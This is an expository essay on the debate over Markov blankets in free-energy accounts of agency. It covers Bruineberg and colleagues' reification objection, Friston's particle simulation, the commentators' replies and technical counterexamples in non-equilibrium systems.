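# "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets": an objection to free-energy accounts of agency

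## Markov blankets and how the free energy principle came to use them

A Markov blanket is a set of variables in a statistical model that, once known, makes another variable independent of everything else in the model. The free energy principle, a theory of living systems that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, also uses the term. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers in that field have come to treat this feature of models as though it were a real boundary between an agent and its environment. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed boundary a "Friston blanket", and they deny that the scientific credibility of Pearl blankets carries over to Friston blankets.

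### The statistical tool

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in a 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning. The practical problem behind it was relevance. A program that stores a great many variables cannot consult all of them for every question, so it needs a rule for which ones to ignore. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, state the rule in terms of conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, if, once one knows Z, learning X says nothing more about Y. In symbols,

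P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z)

for all values x, y and z, provided z has a probability above zero.

A Bayesian network shows many such independences in one drawing. Each variable is a node, and arrows run into it from the variables its probability directly depends on. No path of arrows may lead back to where it started. An arrow runs from a parent to a child, and two variables that share a child are co-parents.

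Bruineberg and colleagues explain this with a burglar alarm, a variant of an example of Pearl's. The alarm reacts to movement in the house, which may come from a burglar or from the neighbour's cat. A power surge can also set it off. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have agreed to phone if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when nothing has rung. Writing b for burglar, c for cat, m for movement, e for power surge, a for alarm, t for tinnitus, and g and j for the two calls, the whole network comes to

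p(a, b, c, e, g, j, t, m) = p(b) p(c) p(m | b, c) p(e) p(a | m, e) p(t) p(g | a) p(j | a, t)

where each factor gives the probability of one variable in terms of its parents alone.

The variable "movement" has two parents, burglar and cat, and one child, the alarm, and all three bear on whether something moved. A power surge is ordinarily unrelated to movement, but it becomes relevant once the alarm is known to have gone off. Learning that there was no surge then makes movement much more probable, since something must have triggered the alarm. In general, co-parents become relevant to each other once their common effect is known. The Markov blanket of "movement" is therefore cat, burglar, alarm and power surge, and anyone who knows those four learns nothing more about movement from the phone calls.

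The blanket of "John calls" is smaller. It contains only alarm and tinnitus, the node's parents, because John's call has no children in the network and therefore no co-parents. Gloria's call is normally good evidence that John will call too, but it adds no information for someone who already knows whether the alarm rang.

Pearl and colleagues show that parents, children and co-parents always form a blanket, though not necessarily the smallest one. In 1988 Pearl had used a separate term, "Markov boundary", for the smallest. Later textbooks use the two terms interchangeably, and Bruineberg and colleagues follow them in using "Markov blanket" for the minimal set. Neither definition involves space, time or physical contact. John's blanket, for example, consists of a device in someone else's house and a condition of his own hearing.

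### Free energy and active inference

Someone knocks on a watermelon and hears a resonant sound, y. The hidden state x is whether the melon is ripe. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of ripeness after the knock (the "posterior"):

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

Computing p(y), the overall probability of hearing that sound, requires summing over every possible hidden state. The sum is easy for a melon with two states, but it is often infeasible for a model with many interacting variables.

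Variational inference swaps the sum for a search. One picks a manageable family of distributions q(x) and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. Since the divergence contains the very posterior that one lacks, one minimises a different quantity, the variational free energy:

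F = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x, y) ) = KL( q(x) ‖ p(x | y) ) − ln p(y)

The middle expression contains only quantities one can compute. The right-hand side shows why minimising F helps. The term −ln p(y), called surprise, is large when the observation is improbable under the model. Because the divergence cannot be negative, F is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal only when q is the exact posterior.

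Suppose half of all melons are ripe, and that 80 per cent of ripe ones and 20 per cent of unripe ones sound resonant. A resonant knock then has a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is about 0.69, and the correct posterior probability of ripeness is 0.8. A listener who stays at fifty-fifty has a free energy of about 0.92. Moving to 0.8 lowers it to about 0.69, the minimum. In larger models, Markov blankets reduce the computation at this stage, because common versions of the method update each variable using only the variables in its blanket.

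Active inference applies the same scheme to living things. An organism must infer the hidden causes of the activity at its sensory receptors. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, give the example of a spider, which has no direct access to the fly and must rely on vibrations in the web. Unlike a statistician with a fixed data set, an organism can also change its data, so it has two ways of lowering free energy. Revising its beliefs, q, can reduce only the divergence, and active inference identifies this with perception. Acting on the world produces different observations and so changes the surprise. According to the theory, an organism choosing between courses of action picks the one with the lowest free energy *expected* over some future period.

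According to the free energy principle, any system that persists, whether or not it is an organism, can be described as minimising variational free energy. The qualification "can be described as" is important. The engineer de Vries (2026) keeps it in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, writing that under suitable assumptions such systems behave as if they minimised free energy. The principle also does not require an organism to have a model of its surroundings in its head. Kirchhoff and colleagues hold that the organism *is* the model, in the way that a fish's whole physiology reflects the dynamics of the water it lives in.

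### The particle simulation of 2013

Early work on active inference used Markov blankets in the same limited way as other work in statistics. Bruineberg and colleagues date the change in use to 2012 and 2013 and single out Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013) as the model for later work.

Earlier arguments for the principle held, roughly, that the states of a system that failed to minimise free energy would disperse, so any system that survives must be minimising it. Friston found this somewhat tautological and reversed the argument. He argued that any system that exists will *appear* to minimise free energy, provided that it has a Markov blanket and is ergodic. A system is ergodic if, in the long run, the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed probability.

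On this argument, blankets arise almost automatically if forces act only over short distances, because things far apart then cannot influence each other directly, and whatever lies between them forms a blanket. Friston's example is the surface of a cell. A candle flame has no blanket, because gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of interaction almost at once. A blanket divides the world into four groups of states. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states. Internal states influence active states, which in turn influence external states. The sensory and active states make up the blanket.

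The mathematical part, which Friston calls a heuristic proof, starts from the system's long-run probabilities. Random jolts keep scattering the system, so these probabilities can stay constant only if its average motion carries it back, on balance, towards the states it occupies most often. That motion depends on probabilities for the whole system, including the external states, but the blanket prevents the motion of the internal and active states from depending directly on the external ones. Friston therefore averages over the external states, so that the internal and active states move according to what the external states are likely to be, given the state of the blanket. The internal states can then be read as encoding a probability distribution over the outside world, a q in the sense above, and on that reading their motion is a descent on variational free energy.

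To show this happening, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles in a viscous fluid. Each particle has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical quantities that follow the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic behaviour. Particles repel each other strongly, and those whose electrochemical states agree also attract each other, though more weakly. An outside force pulls all of them towards the centre. Each particle's electrochemical state also responds to the average state of the particles within one unit of it. Friston picked a third of the particles at random and stopped them from influencing the others electrochemically, though they could still push and pull them. He ran the simulation for 2,048 simulated seconds and analysed it as follows.

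1. He drew up a matrix, A, of which particle affects which, entering a link wherever two particles had been in electrochemical contact at least once in the last 256 seconds.
2. He read the matrix as a network of arrows and computed B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, which picks out the children, parents and co-parents of any particle or group of particles.
3. He scored every particle by how strongly it belonged to the most densely interconnected cluster, and declared the top eight to be internal.
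4. He used B to find the blanket of those eight. Blanket particles that external particles influence became sensory, and the remaining ones active. Everything outside the blanket became external.

When the particles are coloured by group and shown at their positions in the fluid, the eight internal ones sit close together, and the sensory and active ones surround them in a ring that looks a lot like a cell membrane. The particles without electrochemical influence have drifted to the edge of the fluid.

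Friston then used the electrochemical activity of the internal particles to predict the movements of the 82 external ones. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five of the true predictions beat the best of the reversed ones, a result with a 0.00052 probability of occurring by chance. He also removed the electrochemical influence of the active, the sensory or the internal particles in turn. Each time, the structure broke up within 512 seconds, while the undamaged soup held its shape.

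The predictions show only that the inside and outside are statistically dependent, as one would expect of almost any two things that influence each other through an intermediary. That falls well short of inference in the ordinary sense. The damage test shows only that the arrangement depends on the interactions that built it.

The ring itself owes much to decisions that Friston made. Eight internal particles is a stipulation, and Bruineberg and colleagues point out that a different cut-off would have given more or fewer. They also ask why the matrix contains only electrochemical influence when the simulation includes Newtonian forces as well. A particle barred from electrochemical influence can shove its neighbour across the soup, and the matrix will show no link from one to the other. The threshold for a link is a choice too. One contact in 256 seconds counts as much as constant contact,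 and a stricter rule would have produced a different matrix and so, very possibly, a different blanket. The analysis further assumes that the soup had reached a steady state, in which the system keeps changing while the probabilities of its states stay constant, by the time the run stopped. As for the membrane-like shape, links in the matrix require closeness, so the particles linked to a tight cluster are bound to be the ones lying around it. (Whether a matrix of this kind yields blankets in Pearl's sense at all is a separate mathematical dispute.)

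Friston acknowledged that a system can have many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of its cells, and so on. He asked whether this means lifelike behaviour is everywhere, and conjectured that living things might be the systems whose blankets vary least over time. He then noted that a petrified stone's blanket would also vary very little.

### From blankets to agents

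Much of the later literature lacks this hesitation. In *Answering Schrödinger's question*, Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018) suggest that one can think of a blanket as the surface of a cell, as the states of the sense organs, or as "carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web" around a province. In *Multiscale integration*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019) describe the result as a statistical ontology of living systems, an account of what such systems are and where they end. They write that a cell has a Markov blanket and that the blanket is its outer membrane. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, whom Bruineberg and colleagues quote at length, held in 2017 that if the blanket breaks down, the agent disappears. This usage is still current in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), which introduces the blanket as a statistical boundary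 between agent and environment.

Kirchhoff and colleagues took the boldest step in 2018. They argued that a system with a Markov blanket will appear to minimise free energy, which amounts to maximising the evidence for a model, and that the model is the system itself. They concluded that any such system can be thought of as "some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'" that is optimising the evidence for its own existence. Read literally, this makes a Markov blanket sufficient for some kind of agency, without requiring goals, metabolism or a nervous system.

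Two pendulum clocks hung from one movable beam, as Christiaan Huygens hung them in the seventeenth century, will fall into step. Given the motion of the beam, the pendulums move independently of each other, so the beam is a Markov blanket and, by the argument just given, each clock is inferring the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept this and call it "mere active inference". They reserve the word "autonomous" for systems capable of "adaptive active inference". A pendulum has no options to compare, but an adaptive system has a model that extends into the future, so it can compare the likely results of different actions before taking one. For example, an animal that cannot swim keeps away from the riverbank without having to fall in first.

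The distinction makes the position more believable, but the explanation now depends on the depth of a system's model in time rather than on its blanket. The clocks and the animal both have blankets but differ in this depth, which a blanket does not supply. *A Matter of Time* (2026) uses Markov blankets but expressly denies that having one is enough to make a system alive or an agent.

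## The objection that a model is mistaken for the thing modelled

A Markov blanket can show where an agent ends only if it is a feature of the world, and not just of somebody's model of the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that nobody has established this. Their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The definition of a Markov blanket applies to models, and researchers on the free energy principle have carried it over to physical systems without giving a reason.
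2. Read as the boundary of an agent, a blanket takes in things that plainly belong to the environment.
3. Which blanket one finds depends on the model one chose beforehand.
4. So the mathematics cannot by itself settle where an agent ends, and anyone who says that it does owes a separate argument.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article together with short commentaries, several of them by people whose work it criticises.

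### From the map to the territory

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Markov blankets began as aids to modelling, and that free-energy theorists now treat them as real features of the systems being modelled. They compare Markov blankets to contour lines, which they class as aids to using a map, unlike marks that stand for things in the landscape, such as rivers.

Bruineberg and colleagues use Friston's particle simulation as their main example. They distinguish the real primordial soup, the simulated one, and the matrix of links between the simulated particles. Friston found his Markov blanket in the matrix, but he wrote of physical systems that "possess" blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues call this reification, which means unjustifiably treating a feature of a model as a feature of the thing modelled.

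*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* quotes a passage that shows this slide most clearly, from Micah Allen and Friston's *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* (2018). On one page Allen and Friston write that an organism's boundary "can be described as" a Markov blanket, which commits them only to a choice of model. On the next they write that "the very existence of a system depends upon conserving its boundary", and they give "Markov blanket" as the technical name for that boundary, so that part of a description becomes something an organism cannot exist without. In *The seductive allure of cargo cult computationalism* (2022), Allen agrees with the critics that researchers credit blankets with properties they do not have, and counts papers that Allen co-wrote among the field's lapses.

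Bruineberg and colleagues think that two research programmes have been confused with each other. In "inference with a model", a scientist or an organism uses a model to work out something hidden. For example, neuroscientists have used brain recordings and eye movements to decide which of several models a person's brain might be using to direct their gaze. A blanket in either the scientists' model or the brain's only reduces the calculation needed. In "inference within a model", the researcher represents the organism and its surroundings together as one network and looks for a blanket in it to learn where the organism ends. Only the second programme needs Friston blankets, and the success of the first is not evidence for the second.

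The philosopher Mel Andrews (2022), in *Making reification concrete*, replies that scientists routinely pretend, much as children agree that the sand is lava. On Andrews's definition, reification occurs only when the pretence misleads us about what causes what. For Andrews, saying that a cell has a Markov blanket is a modelling move, and nobody should read it as an assertion about cells. Such models help people think, but people learn nothing about any natural system from them until someone connects them with measurements.

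This defence clears the field of a fallacy, but only with the large concession that we have so far learned nothing from its models about where organisms end. It also fits badly with what some of the modellers wrote. In *Multiscale integration*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues stated: "The claims we are making about the boundaries of cognitive systems are ontological."

Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, in *Scientific realism about Friston blankets without literalism* (2022), defend the view that blankets describe something real. They accuse the critics of a "literalist fallacy", the assumption that a blanket can represent a real boundary only if the organism literally has a Markov blanket. Idealised models throughout science represent things partially and approximately. They say the blanket represents autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing keeps producing its own parts and boundary.

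The point about idealisation is sound, but it doesn't answer the objection. Bruineberg and colleagues separate the two positions themselves, and they expressly deny accusing anyone of believing that the world consists of nodes and arrows. They ask why this statistical pattern, rather than any other, should represent the boundary. Mentioning autopoiesis specifies what the blanket is supposed to represent, but doesn't by itself give a reason to think that it does.

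Kiefer and Hohwy give a better reply in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. They argue that a theory represents the world when the relations among its variables mirror relations among real things, whether the model is made of symbols or bits of pasta. For example, a walker can correctly predict a steep climb from closely spaced contour lines on a map, even though the hill has no such lines on it.

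Kiefer and Hohwy are right about contour lines, and Bruineberg and colleagues chose a poor analogy. We can in principle attribute a pattern of conditional independence to the world. Kiefer and Hohwy add that whether living things have such a pattern is an empirical question. Even if they do, a blanket could record a true independence without being the edge of an agent, just as a contour line records a true height without being the edge of the hill.

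Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the critics' appeal to map and territory is itself fallacious. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats the charge. They give two arguments. The first is that the theory involves two maps and distinguishes between them. A scientist models a whole system, and within that system the internal states track the external ones, so the internal states can be treated as estimates of the external ones. The scientist is therefore mapping something that itself acts like a map. This does not require the system to literally perform inference.

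That would answer the charge that the theory confuses the scientist's inferences with the organism's. But Bruineberg and colleagues had already called this doubling of models fairly harmless, if one is careful. They object to the division into internal and external states, which the argument takes for granted. Ramstead and colleagues even remark that without a Markov blanket there could be no map, and so no fallacy.

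Their second argument is that the free energy principle yields the best possible model of a system, given what the modeller knows. It relies on the principle of maximum entropy, which tells us to choose the most spread-out probability distribution that our information allows, since any other would assume something we do not know. Reversing the sign of the variational free energy gives

−F = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) + Σ q(x) ln p(x, y)

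The first term on the right is the entropy of q. The second penalises q for giving weight to states that are improbable under the model p. Minimising free energy therefore amounts to maximising the entropy of q under a constraint from p.

The equivalence is real, but someone has to write down p, including the variables and dependencies that determine every blanket. Ramstead and colleagues themselves say that the choice of model does "most of the heavy lifting", and they accept that a scientist who treats a model as the true one has reified it. So the best inference from a given p does not show whether p divides the world in the right place.

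### The doctor's hammer

The second premise rests on the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon at a patient's knee, which stretches the thigh muscle. The stretch sends a signal to motor neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg kick. The patient can also kick on purpose, in which case the brain sends a command to the same neurons. Somebody else can also move the leg by kicking it.

Bruineberg and colleagues turn this into a small Bayesian network. Write d for the doctor's intention, i for the patient's, h for the hammer, c for the motor command, s for the spinal neurons, k for the outside kick and m for the movement of the leg. Then

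p(d, i, h, c, s, k, m) = p(d) p(i) p(h | d) p(c | i) p(s | h, c) p(k) p(m | s, k)

Suppose the motor command is the internal state whose boundary we want to find. Its Markov blanket includes its parent, the patient's intention; its child, the spinal neurons; and its co-parent, the hammer.

This is statistically correct, because anyone estimating whether there was a command needs to know whether there was a hammer tap. Suppose the neurons fire whenever there is a tap or a command, and at no other time, and that each independently has a one-in-ten chance of occurring. Given that the neurons fired, the probability of a command is about 0.53. If we then learn that there was no tap, it rises to 1, and if we learn that there was a tap, it falls back to 0.1.

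It is absurd as an account of where the patient ends, because in Friston's scheme the hammer in the doctor's hand would be one of the patient's sensory states.

Choosing a different internal state does not help. The blanket of the spinal neurons consists of the hammer, the command, the movement and the stranger's kick. Friston's rules make the last two active states, so the kick gets the same status as the patient's own movement. The problem is general, because co-parents include every other direct cause of whatever the agent affects. Keeping them puts parts of the environment in the boundary, but dropping them removes the guarantee of conditional independence, which was the reason for using a Markov blanket.

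A realist could accept the result. Colombo (2022), in *Nothing but a useful tool?*, points out on the realist's behalf that a model may be accurate even if its boundary is counterintuitive. This is fair, since science has often overruled intuition. But the literature also identifies blankets with cell membranes and sense organs, and a realist who includes the hammer has to give up that identification.

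Hesp, in *Spatiotemporal constraints of causality* (2022), tries to remove the stray co-parents instead. Real interactions take time, so Hesp draws the network over successive moments, with each variable influencing only its neighbours. Hesp also lets the chosen variable change twice as fast as its neighbours, which change twice as fast as theirs. Under these conditions every co-parent of the chosen variable is also one of its parents, so nothing enters the blanket merely because it affects something the chosen variable also affects.

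Hesp's condition specifies when a blanket would behave like a boundary. It fails in the knee-jerk network because the hammer acts on the spinal neurons without acting directly on the motor command. This example doesn't settle whether organisms in general meet the condition, and Hesp proposes that research into the origin of life examine when such closure stays stable.

### Boundaries that depend on the model

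The obvious complaint about the knee-jerk example is that the network is too crude. The hammer strikes a tendon, the muscle stretches, and a nerve carries the signal to the spinal cord. If we add a variable for that nerve signal, it becomes the direct cause of the spinal activity and takes the hammer's place in the blanket.

The hammer has gone only because we redrew the network, not because the patient changed. We could also keep adding detail. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who argues that the boundary would then retreat inwards from the eye and the fingertip to the molecules at a single synapse, because whichever cause we pick, another lies nearer the brain.

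Bayesian model selection, the usual method of choosing between models, weighs how well each model fits the data against how complicated it is. Its choice is not final, because it depends on the data available and the models compared. Someone working only with brain scans, for example, cannot recover the firing of single neurons. A simple network may be the best model for predicting a kick but a bad guide to anatomy. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a model's blanket can mark a real boundary only if there is a good reason to start from that model, and that given such a reason, it is unclear what the blanket adds.

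Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado (2022), in *Redressing the emperor in causal clothing*, reach a similar result by thinking about action. A rat that has learned that a light signals food treats the light differently when the rat itself has switched it on. To make that distinction, an animal has to represent its own action as coming from outside the system it is learning about. But to everyone else that action is just another event in the world, as the doctor's tap is to the patient. They infer that what counts as inside or outside depends on who is modelling and for what purpose.

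In *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors* (2022), Friston concedes that no particular Markov blanket is privileged. He says there may be many ways to divide up a system at any given scale, and he thinks the knee-jerk example illustrates this well. He also concedes that no scale is privileged, but he denies that the divisions are arbitrary.

Both statements can be true. Once we have fixed the variables, it may be a fact about the world which of them are independent of which, and each blanket would then correspond to such a fact. Kiefer and Hohwy also hold that there are many sets of dependencies, some more interesting than others, and that one can be a realist about any of them. But someone who wants to know where an agent ends needs a rule for choosing among the blankets, and Friston does not offer one.

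The neuroscientist Jeff Beck (2022), in *Markov blankets and Bayesian territories*, rejects the contrast between model and reality. Beck argues that we have only models, whose purpose is to summarise past observations and predict new ones. The observations, if anything, are the "territory". A blanket found among them identifies an object in a useful sense, because we can ignore what lies inside it (what protons are made of, for example) and usually still predict what happens outside.

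Beck's view is consistent, and it preserves a good use for blankets by giving up the disputed claim, since a boundary we draw because it helps us predict will shift with what we are trying to predict. Beck also recommends speaking of objects and environments instead of agents and environments, to avoid confusion.

Facchin, in *There is no "inference within a model"* (2022), thinks the critics were too gentle. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, children and co-parents, so one must pick out the variable before finding its blanket. Likewise, one must know which variables make up an organism before finding the organism's blanket, so using the blanket to discover the organism is circular. Friston's simulation supports this, since he declared eight particles internal before he looked for their blanket. Someone who already knows roughly what an organism contains might still learn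 from the statistics what lies at its edge.

Defenders disagree about how serious this is. Kiefer and Hohwy say that we can tell organisms from their environments well enough without the free energy principle, and that its main interest is in explaining how systems *maintain* their boundaries. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff still hope to use blankets to locate boundaries in hard cases, such as whether a mind extends into the tools a person uses, but the record so far is not encouraging. Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, observe that Hohwy has used blankets to argue that the mind stops at the skull, while the philosopher Andy Clark has used the same formalism to argue that its boundary shifts as we act.

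Facts of another kind may settle such cases. Pendulum clocks like Huygens's synchronise when they hang on the same wall but not when they hang on opposite walls. Colling (2022), in *Return of the math*, notes that we cannot predict from a model of the synchronised motion which pairs will synchronise. For that we need to know that the wall carries vibrations between the clocks. Colling argues that blanket theorists likewise need facts about mechanisms to justify putting a boundary in one place rather than another.

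### Literalism, realism and instrumentalism

Bruineberg and colleagues think anyone who still wants to draw boundaries with Markov blankets has three options. According to literalism, the world is a network of interacting systems made up of smaller networks, and blankets are parts of it. According to realism, blankets are parts of models but represent real boundaries. According to instrumentalism, blankets are only useful devices.

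Literalism would make it legitimate to infer from the model to the world, because there would be no gap between them. But it is a large metaphysical theory, and work on free energy could not establish it because that work would presuppose it. Colombo suggests that a literalist might be content with this, as are those who hold that the universe is fundamentally a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by simple rules.

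Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone!*, points out that a slime mould can replace its entire outer membrane in roughly four to ten minutes. If the blanket consists of particular particles, it disappears long before the organism does. A realist can reply that an arrangement of parts persists, but must then explain, before looking for any blanket, how to recognise that arrangement while the material changes.

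Realism also faces the problem in the third premise, because it needs a reason to prefer one model's blanket to another's. Some authors propose counting only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy, but far too many things fit that description for it to help.

Instrumentalism avoids these problems. Bruineberg and colleagues call it "less problematic but also less interesting", since a useful fiction cannot determine where the mind ends. Ramstead (2021) still embraces it in *The empire strikes back*. Ramstead argues that the free energy principle is physics and not metaphysics, that scientific models are literally false but help us understand the world, and that the "formal ontology" of earlier papers was always just a project to build testable models of boundaries. This is hard to reconcile with *Multiscale integration*, whose first author was Ramstead, and with the 2022 paper by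 Ramstead and colleagues, who write that a thing would not exist if one could not separate its states from everything else.

Hipólito and van Es (2022), in *Free-energy pragmatics*, go further. They say that to explain how a baseball player catches a ball, we should study the player, the ball and the field, but to explain the whole play we must add the other players and the score. In their view, there is no further fact about where the relevant system ends, and we should stop looking for one.

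Colombo doubts that instrumentalism is as safe as it looks. Anyone who defends a model as a tool has to show that it works, for instance that it makes new predictions or guides interventions. Colombo thinks it is unclear whether active-inference models have done so.

Friston answers "Yes" when asked whether the free energy principle uses Markov blankets in an ontological sense. He explains that they are used to model the actual boundaries of living systems, and that one may be a realist or an instrumentalist about the models. This is a weaker claim than the "Yes" suggests, because a scientist can try to model a real boundary and get it wrong. Ramstead says something different, and neither of them agrees with Andrews, who holds that such models need not aim at truth at all. If the theory's own defenders cannot agree on what kind of claim it makes, the critics were right to complain of ambiguity.

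Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, suggest that the options lie on a continuum. A researcher can start with a blanket as a mere tool and then add detail to the model, such as how a cell rebuilds its membrane. As the model makes more specific claims about mechanisms, it becomes more reasonable to treat it as a description of the real system.

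Seth and colleagues apply the same idea to the difference between *being* a model and *having* one. The Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, is at most a model of its surroundings to an observer. A brain may actually have a model, and they think we are justified in saying so if the hypothesis leads to testable predictions that we would not otherwise have made.

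This is the most practical of the proposals because it specifies what kind of work would justify a stronger claim. Accepting it also means conceding much of the original objection, since further along the continuum the added biology supplies most of the evidence that the boundary is real. Seth and colleagues maintain that the blanket still contributes by specifying the parts of a model that deal with boundaries, but this is a much smaller role than determining where an agent ends.

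## Whether real boundaries have the required mathematical property

Realists about Markov blankets hold that living things actually have the pattern of conditional independence that a blanket describes. A physical barrier such as a membrane or skin does not guarantee this pattern. Even when the barrier is the only connection between inside and outside, someone who knows its state can, in general, still learn more about the inside by looking at the outside.

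### One object in two settings

Friston denies that Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are different things. He describes a Pearl blanket as the smallest Markov blanket in a static network without loops, and a Friston blanket as "exactly the same thing" in a system that changes over time. Ramstead agrees, and compares this to the number 1, which is the same number whether we treat it as a natural number or a real number, although only the reals include anything between 1 and 2.

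Parr (2022) argues in *What's special about space?* that blankets are defined by conditional probabilities, whether those probabilities come from a burglar alarm or from the long-run behaviour of a physical system. Parr imagines three beads in a row, joined by two springs that push neighbours apart when they are too close and pull them back when too far away. Anyone who knows the position of the middle bead learns nothing more about the left bead from the right one. The middle bead is therefore a Markov blanket in the ordinary sense, and it also sits physically between the other two.

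Bruineberg and colleagues reply that moving to a changing system requires choosing which probabilities to use. Friston names two candidates, the probabilities of states at a steady state and the probabilities of whole histories, or "paths". The choice affects what counts as a blanket. In many systems the present separates the past from the future and is therefore a Pearl blanket, but Friston and two colleagues wrote in 2021 that it is not a blanket of the steady state. A Friston blanket also requires "sparse coupling", a restriction on which groups of states may directly influence which others, while Pearl's definition requires neither a steady state nor sparse coupling.

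Whether to speak of one object or two is partly a matter of wording, but Ramstead's comparison supports the critics more than it supports Ramstead. There is no natural number between 1 and 2, but there are real numbers between them, so a theorem that holds in one setting may fail in another. Pearl's theorem that a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents form a blanket applies to networks without loops, and it does not carry over to a diagram of which parts of a changing system influence which.

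### A barrier that is not a blanket

Take an external state e, a barrier b and an internal state i. Each drifts back towards zero at rate 1 and receives independent random jolts with a variance of 2 per unit time. The external state drives the barrier and the barrier drives the internal state, both with strength 1:

de/dt = −e + noise

db/dt = −b + e + noise

di/dt = −i + b + noise

Nothing passes from e to i except through b. At the steady state the variances and covariances no longer change, so we can find them by setting their rates of change to zero. This gives cov(e, i) = 0.25, cov(e, b) = 0.5, cov(b, i) = 0.875 and var(b) = 1.5. All three variables have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, for which conditional independence means that the covariance remaining once we know b is zero. Here it is

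cov(e, i | b) = 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.875 / 1.5 = −1/24

The barrier is therefore not a Markov blanket, because i depends on past values of b and we know only the present one. Suppose b is at its average value and e is high. Since e has been pushing b upwards, b was probably lower until recently, and i, which lags behind b, is probably low too. Knowing e therefore helps to predict i even when b is known. In this example it helps very little, since the correlation between e and i given b is only about −0.04.

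Now let each state decay at rate 2, and couple e with b and b with i in both directions with strength 1. The covariance of e and i is still 0.25, but cov(e, b) and cov(b, i) are both 0.5 and var(b) is 1, so the remainder is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 / 1 = 0. As before, e and i interact only through b, but this barrier is an exact blanket.

The second system is at equilibrium, a special kind of steady state in which a recording played backwards would be statistically indistinguishable from the original. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, explain why equilibrium helps. The probability of a state then depends only on its energy. If inside and outside interact only through the barrier, the energy is a sum of two parts, one involving the inside and the barrier and the other the barrier and the outside:

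p(i, b, e) ∝ exp(−βE₁(i, b)) × exp(−βE₂(b, e))

where β is a constant set by the temperature. Once b is fixed, the first factor depends only on i and the second only on e, which is conditional independence. Parr's beads form a blanket for the same reason, since the energy of each spring depends only on the two beads it joins. But organisms stay alive by taking in energy and keeping away from equilibrium, so this argument does not cover them.

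### Counterexamples and Friston's answer

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that Friston's papers use "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. The first, from 2013, is that external states must not directly affect internal or active states, and internal states must not directly affect external or sensory states. The second, from later papers, is conditional independence at the steady state. Biehl and colleagues give counterexamples showing that neither condition implies the other. The one-way barrier above meets the first condition but not the second.

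The influences in the matrix of Friston's particle simulation run in loops, so Pearl's theorem does not guarantee that the ring of blanket particles makes the inside independent of the outside.

Biehl and colleagues also found that meeting both conditions is not enough for Friston's conclusion that internal states appear to infer external ones. One step in the proof drops terms that link the motion of internal and active states to the sensory states, but these terms are not zero in general. A later step shows that the divergence between the distribution the internal states supposedly encode and the correct posterior does not vary with the internal and active states. Friston took this to mean that the two distributions are equal, but the divergence could be constant and still not be zero.

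Some later papers repair the first of these steps by assuming that the troublesome terms are absent. Biehl and colleagues show that, combined with the condition on influence, this assumption prevents sensory states from acting directly on internal states, and active states from acting directly on external ones. The four groups then form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal. The word "sensory" seems wrong for states that can affect internal states only through active ones, as if signals from the eye could reach the brain only by way of the muscles.

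Biehl and colleagues say their critique doesn't apply to models that simply assume an agent that minimises free energy. They also leave open whether the proof could be fixed.

Friston and two colleagues answered in 2021 that the free energy principle applies only to blankets that arise under sparse coupling, which excludes the counterexample. In the 2022 commentary, Friston also describes such linear systems as edge cases. A theorist may restrict a theory's scope, but this restriction is a serious concession because the principle was supposed to cover any system that persists, and a linear system at a steady state persists indefinitely.

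### Systems far from equilibrium

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined how often sparse coupling produces a blanket in linear systems with loops. Most parameter settings produced no blanket, because activity travels round the loops and creates dependencies between parts that are not directly coupled. Friston had proposed extra conditions to guarantee a blanket, but they held only under tight restrictions on the parameters. Friston objected that linear models describe living systems poorly.

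Aguilera and colleagues therefore tested two nonlinear systems. They measured conditional mutual information, which is how much information the outside provides about the inside when the state of the barrier is already known. It is zero if there is a blanket and positive otherwise.

Aguilera and colleagues first tested a pair of Lorenz systems, each with three variables, coupled only through one variable in each. They used standard chaotic settings (σ = 10, β = 8/3, ρ = 32) and a coupling of 0.5. They started ten million trajectories at random points and estimated the probabilities by sorting each variable into 25 bins. The conditional mutual information was near zero for an uncoupled pair and clearly higher for the coupled one. Six variables with 25 bins each make about 244 million cells, far more than the number of trajectories, so the comparison with the uncoupled pair is more informative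 than the absolute values. Friston and colleagues had earlier reported a blanket in this system, but only after replacing its true distribution with a Gaussian approximation.

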